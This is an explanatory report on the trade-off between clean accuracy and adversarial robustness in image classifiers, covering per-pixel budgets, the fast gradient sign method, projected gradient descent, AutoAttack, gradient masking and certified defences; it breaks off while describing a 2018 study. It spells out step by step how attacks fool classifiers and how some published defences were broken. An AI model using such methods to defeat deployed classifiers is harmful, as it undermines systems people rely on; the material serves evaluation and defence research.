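# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in image classifiers: the trade-off under a per-pixel perturbation budget

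## What do accuracy and robustness mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Most are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. Developers usually measure a classifier's clean accuracy, the share of new, unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a network could score well on this measure and still misclassify pictures after small, deliberately chosen changes that a person would not notice. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust to the extent that it still classifies such pictures correctly.

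Accuracy and robustness tend to conflict. Researchers can now train classifiers that withstand many small changes to an image, but these classifiers usually make more errors on unaltered images than the best classifiers trained for accuracy alone. The measured gap depends on what counts as a small change and which errors are counted.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs that Krizhevsky documents in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, making 3,072 numbers in all. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The classifier uses the numbers to compute one score per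 class and returns the class with the highest score.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so a network gets 500 training examples of each class instead of 5,000 and has to make finer distinctions, such as between maples and oaks. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Its most used portion comes from an annual recognition contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. ImageNet's download page lists nearly 1.3 million training images. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, each photograph becomes a list of 150,528 numbers.

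*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name that tests robust classifiers on all three datasets. For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 images because attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too long. The model counts in the table come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images in the robustness test | Largest change per colour value | Robust models listed, mid-2026 |
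|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 5,000 | 4/255 | 30 |

### The per-pixel budget

A test of robustness needs a limit on how much an attacker may change the image. Without one, the attacker could paint a truck over the cat, and "truck" would then be the right answer. The most common limit is a per-pixel budget, written ε, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of every pixel by at most ε. With a budget of 8/255, about 3.1% of the full range, a red value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale can become anything from 112 to 128. With 4/255, about 1.6% of the range, it can become anything from 116 to 124.

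Even this small budget gives the attacker around 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions of a single CIFAR-10 picture, because each of the picture's 3,072 numbers has 17 possible whole-number values. Nobody can check that many versions one by one. The attacker in RobustBench's tests also knows everything about the classifier, including every internal weight.

Papers call the per-pixel budget an ℓ∞ bound, because the ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single value. The main alternative is an ℓ2 bound, which limits straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench runs a separate CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, on the 0 to 1 scale. The two bounds permit quite different attacks, so a robustness score under one is no substitute for a score under the other. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 size of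 that change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing only one value, by 0.5, stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Bunzel treats the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 as the weaker threat.

Because the ℓ∞ rule limits the change to each number separately, Croce and colleagues can apply the same limit of 4/255 to ImageNet classifiers that take pictures of different sizes.

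Both rules approximate what people can see, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. RobustBench takes its budgets from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the correct label should stay the same after any allowed change. This assumption matters because the test marks an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the original picture's label.

### Why tiny changes add up

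The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. If the attacker adds a change δᵢ to each number xᵢ, the score moves by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. To push it up as far as possible, the attacker spends the whole budget on every number, adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each number then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the largest possible shift is

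ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) write the largest possible change in a linear classifier's score as εmn, where ε is the budget, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of weights. Chan (2020) explains in *Robustness and Accuracy Trade Off*, a lecture at Purdue University, that "[e]ach perturbation pixel is small, but the sum can be big." For example, if every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, changing one number in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full budget moves the score by about 0.0003, while changing all 3,072 in the right directions moves it by about 0.96.

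The attacker has to choose the right direction for each change, though. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift in this example is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller (the square root of 3,072). This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on an attack that changes each pixel no more than the grain does.

The smallest budget that would bring a given picture to the point of changing class is the distance of its score from zero divided by the same sum of absolute weights. Researchers call this smallest change the minimum distortion, and some studies report it instead of fixing a budget in advance. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, uses a change twice that size, which turns a score into its negative.

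### From the linear case to a one-step attack

A neural network's scores are not linear in the picture, but over a small enough range a straight-line approximation may be good enough to attack. Let J be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of J lists, for each number xᵢ in the picture, the rate gᵢ at which the loss rises as that number rises. For a small change,

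J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants this to be as large as possible. The sum has the same form as before, with g in place of w, so the attacker again moves every number by the full budget, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, similar to those used in training. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

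For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the one-step attack finds the worst allowed change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test digits and 99% of those attacked with a budget of 0.25. That budget is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read the altered ones easily. Much smaller changes can be enough on colour photographs. In one extreme ImageNet case, Carlini and Wagner fooled the Inception v3 network by changing only the last binary digit of each stored value, a step of 1/255.

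The one-step attack also worked on deep networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as evidence that these networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They argued that designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Researchers had previously guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits the linear account as the first to attribute adversarial examples to linearity in high-dimensional spaces, but reports that researchers still have no consensus on why they exist. One gap in the linear argument is that extra pixels need not make a classifier easier to fool. The shift εmn grows with the length of the list only if the average weight does not shrink to match. If we copy every pixel into a block of four and divide each weight by four,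 the list becomes four times longer, but the score and the worst possible shift stay the same.

Real networks seem to be easier to fool when images have more pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes, which varied the number of pixels but kept the content fixed, and attacked many kinds of network at each size. Attacks needed smaller changes at higher resolutions. They also found that real image classes fill far more compact regions than most theorems on the subject assume, which weakens the claim that high-dimensional geometry alone makes adversarial examples inevitable. They leave open whether the shape of the data or the design of the networks is mainly responsible.

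*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival account, attributing adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis could raise or lower robustness by changing the amount of superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that robust training affects superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples. The dispute matters little for measuring robustness, because the one-step attack works whichever account is right.

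### Clean error, boundary error and robust error

Clean error is the share of test images that a classifier gets wrong when nobody has altered them. Robust error is the share for which at least one change within the budget produces a wrong answer. Between them lies boundary error, the share of images that the classifier gets right when unaltered and wrong under some allowed change. The name refers to the decision boundary, the border where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another; these images sit within ε of it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state how the three fit together:

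robust error = clean error + boundary error

For any classifier at any budget, robust error is exactly the sum of clean error and boundary error. The allowed changes include leaving the image as it is, so every clean error is also a robust error, and the remaining robust errors are boundary errors by definition. Robust accuracy, which is 100% minus robust error, therefore can never exceed clean accuracy. The two are equal when ε is zero.

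Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme example in which the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a clean error of 0%. But every point lies within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, lower than that of the perfectly accurate classifier.

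The phrase "total error" is best avoided in this field because it can mean either clean error, the mistakes on unaltered pictures, or robust error, the mistakes after an attacker has had a chance to alter them. In the striped example, the same classifier has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. This report uses "clean error" and "robust error".

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The test set has 10,000 images, so the model classifies 9,368 correctly without an attack and 7,371 correctly under attack. For comparison, the leaderboard also includes an undefended model, which was trained only for clean accuracy.

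| | Leading robust model | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 6.32% (632 images) | 5.22% (522 images) |
| Boundary error | 19.97% (1,997 images) | 94.78% (9,478 images) |
| Robust error | 26.29% (2,629 images) | 100% (10,000 images) |

The robust model makes 110 more mistakes than the undefended one on unaltered pictures, but 7,371 fewer under attack. The gap on unaltered pictures is small partly because the undefended model in this comparison is not a strong one. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel records has 99.50% clean accuracy, or 50 mistakes, and the robust model makes more than twelve times as many.

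The boundary error in the table is also a lower bound, because AutoAttack may fail to find a harmful change even when one exists.

The budget itself causes an error in the other direction. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the leading model and examined the attacked versions of all 2,629 pictures it got wrong. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify each one. A picture counted as still valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that test, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels, and some looked like a different animal. Three colleagues are a small panel, but they did markedly better on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so the attack must have caused much of the confusion. At 8/255, the assumption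 that the right answer never changes is therefore false for roughly 7% of the test set, and the benchmark counts those pictures as the classifier's errors.

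## How is robustness measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Croce and colleagues point out that computing a network's exact robust accuracy under a per-pixel budget is NP-hard even when the network has a single layer, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow. Researchers therefore find upper and lower limits on the true figure. If a classifier gets 30% of the test images wrong, counting both ordinary mistakes and successful attacks, its robust accuracy is at most 70%. If researchers prove that it classifies 40% of the images correctly under every allowed change, its robust accuracy is at least 40%. Almost every published figure is an upper limit, including the leading CIFAR-10 model's 73.71%.

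### A fixed budget or the smallest harmful change

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget and average minimum distortion are two summaries of the same data. Suppose we knew the minimum distortion of every test image, counting it as zero if the classifier gets the unperturbed image wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε would then be the share of images whose minimum distortion is above ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls towards zero, and the area under the curve is the average minimum distortion.

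Robust accuracy at a single budget and average minimum distortion can each mislead. For example, classifier A might fail at 1/255 on half of the images and at 17/255 on the other half, while classifier B fails at 7/255 on every image. At a budget of 8/255, A has a robust accuracy of 50% and B has 0%. At 6/255, A still has 50% but B has 100%. The average minimum distortion is higher for A (9/255) than for B (7/255), although A can be made to misclassify half of the images by changing each pixel by at most one brightness level.

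Accuracy at a fixed budget also doesn't show how a model performs just beyond that budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) plotted accuracy against the budget for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Accuracy dropped sharply just above the budget used in training. Minimum distortion is more useful for undefended models, which tend to score close to 0% at the usual budgets, and the 18-model study in the next section uses it. Both measures can be too high when they are estimated by attacking the model.

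Robust accuracy is an average over a test set. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. They picked CIFAR-10 training images that seemed to lie close to a decision boundary, changed each label to the most likely wrong class, and trained a robust classifier on the altered set. They then attacked the relabelled images to make the classifier predict their original labels. When they relabelled 1% of the training set, the attack worked on 91.10% of the relabelled images whose false label the classifier had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82% at the same 8/255 budget. The relabelled images are easy targets by design, so the gap does not show how many ordinary images are equally fragile. But it does show that a classifier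 can have a respectable average and still fail on nearly all the images in some group.

Comparing papers also requires checking which images each measure counts. Jung and Szyller's attack success rate counts only images that the classifier gets right before the attack, whereas robust accuracy counts all images. The leading CIFAR-10 model therefore has a robust error of 26.29% but an attack success rate of 21.3%.

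### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks descend from projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test. It repeats the one-step attack of the previous section with smaller steps:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵗ⁾) )

In the attack, x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the picture after t steps, g⁽ᵗ⁾ is the gradient of the loss at that picture, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the picture back within the budget.

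1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel's red value is 120, the random start might move it to 125. While its gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection cuts back to the limit of 128. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, and the gradient may have changed sign, in which case the next step lowers the red value to 126. The one-step attack cannot make this kind of correction.

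A network's measured robustness depends on how many steps the attack takes. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. The network was the same each time, so the higher figures only reflect weaker attacks.

They nevertheless conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than projected gradient descent. They tested it on five pictures from each of two datasets, using 100,000 random starting points per picture. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses for any one original were nearly equal, with no outliers.

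Later tests showed that this was too optimistic as a general rule. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the attack depends heavily on the step size and that its loss often levels off after a few steps, so using many steps doesn't show that an attack is strong. The usual loss function was a bigger problem than the step size. Across 43 models, robust accuracy averaged 54.84% under the best version of the standard attack. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered this only to 54.00%, but changing the loss function as well lowered it to 48.53%.

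### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of their improved attack with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack. Its settings are fixed, so researchers testing a new defence cannot choose weak ones, by accident or on purpose.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves the step when progress stalls, for instance when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. After each halving it resumes from the best picture so far.
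- **Targeted Auto-PGD** uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes there are. On ImageNet they are the nine with the highest scores, out of 999.
- **Targeted FAB**, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class. It therefore estimates minimum distortion, and succeeds if the result fits within the budget.
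- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the classifier's scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly when unaltered and all four attacks fail to change that. The attacks run one after another, each on only the images where the earlier ones failed. Combining them matters because different attacks succeed on different images. For one CIFAR-10 model with 79.28% clean accuracy, accuracy was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% under the four attacks run separately. The third attack, FAB, did not succeed on any image. Accuracy under all four combined was 18.50%, lower than under any single attack.

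Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, mostly from papers at leading conferences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the models. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The result for the remaining model differed from the reported figure by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that required far more computation.

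### Gradient masking

Gradient masking usually causes the largest of these errors. It occurs when a defence deprives an attack of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Athalye and colleagues with drawing attention to the problem.

It can arise from something as simple as the scale of a network's scores. If z_y is the score of the correct class and p_y the probability that the network assigns to it, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

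−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is almost 1, every p_i is almost 0 and the whole expression nearly vanishes. Now multiply all the scores by 100. The highest score is still the highest for every possible picture, so the classifier gives exactly the same answers and is exactly as robust as before. But if the correct class used to lead by 5, it now leads by 500. The probability of a wrong class falls to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The attack sees a gradient of zero and has no direction to move in.

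The second loss in AutoAttack removes this problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The ratio stays the same when every score is multiplied by 100, because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. On one model in Croce and Hein's results, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under targeted Auto-PGD with the ratio. On another model, the same two attacks left accuracies of 89.48% and 0.00%.

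Some simple checks can expose gradient masking. One is to let an attack change every pixel value by the full range. The attack can then replace the picture with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers that read ballots, one repeated-gradient attack with this unlimited budget still left accuracy at 16%, which is evidence that the attack was not working properly. Another check is to compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. Attacks that use gradients have more information, so it is a warning sign if they do worse.

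A defence that does well against standard attacks may still be robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it. One withstood attacks that followed gradients through the compression, but failed when the attacker used no gradients or took them from a substitute network. Another, which rebuilt more realistic pictures, lost only a little accuracy under the same adapted attacks. The experimenters could tell the two apart only by designing attacks for each defence.

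Such an attack is called adaptive, and a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others includes adaptive attacks. According to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the checklist also calls for using several different attacks and confirming that each has run long enough. AutoAttack automates these last two requirements, which helps explain its popularity, but it cannot adapt to a new defence. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 literature review, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem and finds no single procedure that covers every type of system.

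### What the leaderboard excludes and corrects

RobustBench deals with the problem partly by refusing some defences. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are generally not zero. This excludes defences that round the input to a few levels, for example.
- They involve no randomness. The same picture must always get the same answer.
- They do not solve a new optimisation problem for each picture, because an attacker can then compute gradients only with great difficulty or expense.

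In Croce and colleagues' experience, uncertified defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

The leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks. It lists AutoAttack's figure next to the best-known robust accuracy, the lowest that any credible attack has established. The two figures differ by more than two percentage points for four CIFAR-10 entries.

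| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best-known robust accuracy | Best-known figure for the model it modifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier model | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a component to a trained network. When an internal signal lies within a set distance of its average over the training set, the component replaces it with that average. Otherwise it leaves the signal unchanged. This is meant to block small variations that an attacker could exploit but that matter little to the classification. Inside the blocked range the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues add the component after training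 because they recognised that the zero gradient would interfere with training, but it interferes with gradient-based attacks in the same way.

The attack behind the correction keeps the real component when it computes the network's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. It lowered the first MeanSparse entry's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so an apparent gain of 1.57 points became a loss of 0.61. The same happened to the second entry.

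The neural ODE defence adds a block that calculates its output by solving a differential equation, which is meant to damp small disturbances. The stronger test used a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares altered pictures on one network and tries them on another. Pictures prepared on the original network, without the extra block, helped to lower the defence's measured robustness from 71.28% to 64.20%, which is again below the original network's figure.

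In the k-winners-take-all defence, each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the picture can alter which values survive, so the gradient is a poor guide to the network's output a short distance away. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and further changes, mainly running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, lowered it to 7.40%. On a different network with the same defence, an adaptive attack left 0.16%. After this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

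Only 16 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries have a best-known figure below AutoAttack's, and apart from the four in the table, the difference is less than 0.4 points. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's figure therefore seems to be within a fraction of a point of what stronger known attacks achieve. The large corrections are all to defences that add an unusual component. Many entries may be uncorrected only because nobody has tried hard to break them, so a new defence with an unusual component and a small lead is suspect until someone has attacked it thoroughly.

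Sampling error also limits precision. If we treat the 10,000 test images as a random sample, a robust accuracy of 73.71% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. For a figure near 60% on the 5,000 ImageNet images, the margin is about 1.4 points. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both are tested on the same images.

### Proving robustness with intervals

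Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which there is a proof that the classifier answers correctly under every allowed change. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. One counterexample would refute such a proof, but Jung and Szyller observe that no single adversarial example can refute a robust accuracy of 70%, because that figure already implies that the classifier fails on some images.

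The cheapest method of proof is interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. It computes two intermediate values and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Its margin, the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong class, is h₁ − h₂ − 0.3. For the unaltered input, the margin is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is positive, so the answer is correct.

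With a budget of 0.1, x₁ can lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The margin is smallest when h₁ is low and h₂ is high, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. This is still positive, so none of the infinitely many allowed changes can alter the answer, and establishing this takes only one pass through the network.

With a budget of 0.15, no attack can succeed, but the method fails to prove this. The same calculation gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1, which does not rule out an attack, whereas the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the highest h₂, which requires a high x₁, and the two cannot occur together. Interval bound propagation does not track such connections, and the error tends to grow from layer to layer.

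More exact methods recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once we fix which it does for every ReLU, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) allows a verifier of this type up to 600 seconds per image.

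Even so, the verifier can prove almost nothing about networks trained only to resist attacks, so the lower limit is almost uninformative for them. De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 41.62% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, but the verifier proved robustness for none of the first 500 test images. At 2/255, another such network kept 73.26% accuracy against AutoAttack, and the verifier proved robustness for 1.2% of those 500 images.

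Researchers get useful proofs by training the network to be provable. In certified training, the loss includes the worst case that interval bound propagation allows, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. The best recent methods mix this with adversarial training:

loss = (1 − a) × loss on attacked images + a × loss from the intervals

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tests different values of the weight *a* on small photographs in 200 classes. As the weight decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy against AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the intervals had too little influence on training.

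### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses this property to give a guarantee for a classifier made of a network that turns the picture into a list of features and a simple rule that classifies those features. If the rule's answer stays the same for any feature change up to r, the whole classifier's answer stays the same for any picture change up to r/L.

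For a per-pixel budget, the most successful design is SortNet. Its layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore raise or lower any score by at most 8/255, so the gap between the two highest scores can shrink by at most 16/255, or about 0.063. If the gap is larger than that, the attacker cannot change the answer. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

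This works only if researchers build the limit into the network. Computing the exact constant of an existing network is NP-hard even with two layers. Khan and colleagues encourage a low constant by penalising violations at randomly sampled points. They rightly call the resulting robustness empirical, since an attacker may find a point the sampling missed. A certificate also usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines this problem on several image classifiers.

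### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for the other methods. It creates many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class would receive at least a share p of the votes, this answer cannot change for any alteration with an ℓ2 size below

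R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, the level Jung and Szyller use, and p = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The guarantee is statistical, because p comes from a sample of votes, and it covers the voting procedure but not the network on its own. If the vote is too close, the procedure declines to answer.

This radius must be large to cover a whole per-pixel budget. For a picture of n values, it must be ε√n in ℓ2, which for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is the 1.74 of the previous section. A certificate with a radius that large also covers changes that the budget forbids, such as turning one pixel from black to white, which has an ℓ2 size of √3, or 1.73.

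Certifying a radius of 1.74 requires heavy noise. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, this shows only that p is above 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A radius of 1.74 therefore requires a σ of at least 0.46, almost half the distance from black to white. At 2/255 the radius is only 0.43, and a σ of 0.25 is enough if about 96% of the votes agree. In larger images, the same per-pixel budget corresponds to a larger ℓ2 radius. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 4/255 corresponds to a radius of 6.1 and would need a σ of about 1.6, more than the full range of a colour value. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by per-pixel radius, with σ as high as 1.00, but De Palma considers smoothing most effective for ℓ2 limits.

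### What a proof costs

One older model on the leaderboard, a five-layer network from a 2020 paper, has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy. At 8/255, this certified accuracy is 32.24%, and the model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are only 0.40 points apart, so we know it far more precisely than that of the model at the top of the table. However, the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

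Results have improved since then. Melis and colleagues compare the leading methods on CIFAR-10, including two from 2026, their own AD-CERT and De Palma's CC-Dist. In both, the network being certified also learns from an adversarially trained network. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation alone | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
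| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| MTL-IBP, a mixed loss without a teacher | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy and CC-Dist the highest clean accuracy. The half-point difference in certified accuracy is small, and De Palma's method averaged 64.43% over six training runs. At 8/255, SortNet leads by more than four points, although it is the older design. De Palma suspects that ordinary ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this budget. He also notes that extra generated training images can improve Lipschitz networks, so the table does not show their best possible results.

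Melis and colleagues offer a relatively fair comparison between adversarially trained and certified networks, because both have the same seven-layer design. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network has 88.67% clean accuracy and the certified one 79.21%, a loss of 9.46 points. At 8/255, the figures are 73.55% and 53.69%, a loss of 19.86 points. De Palma's corresponding pair differs by 23.03 points. Comparing a certified network with the leading adversarially trained model, which has 93.68% clean accuracy, would exaggerate the loss, because that model is much larger and learned from 300 million additional synthetic images.

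The certified network is also weaker against actual attacks. At 8/255 it keeps 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.99% for its adversarially trained counterpart. However, proofs cover 35.84% of the test images, so its true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. For the counterpart, the verifier could not determine whether the network was robust on any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

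The absolute figures are lower still on harder datasets. De Palma tested CC-Dist on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with a budget of only 1/255. CC-Dist averaged 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy.

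## Among undefended models, are the more accurate ones easier to fool?

If higher accuracy by itself reduced robustness, the more accurate undefended models would be easier to fool. A well-known 2018 study found this pattern in a set of ImageNet networks, but tests on newer and larger collections have not confirmed it as a general rule. At the usual perturbation budgets, almost every undefended model fails anyway.

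### The 18-model study

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, made the first broad comparison of robustness with clean accuracy. They attacked 18 ImageNet networks published between 2012 and 2017, with clean accuracy ranging from 41.5% for a small MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet.

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the validation set and, for each network, left out the images it misclassified without an attack. They then estimated the minimum distortion of each remaining image with a targeted attack, which has to make the network give one particular wrong answer.

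1. Pick one of the 999 wrong classes at random as the target.
2. Choose a budget ε and run a many-step gradient attack towards the target class.
3. If the network now answers with the target class, try a smaller ε. If not, try a larger one.
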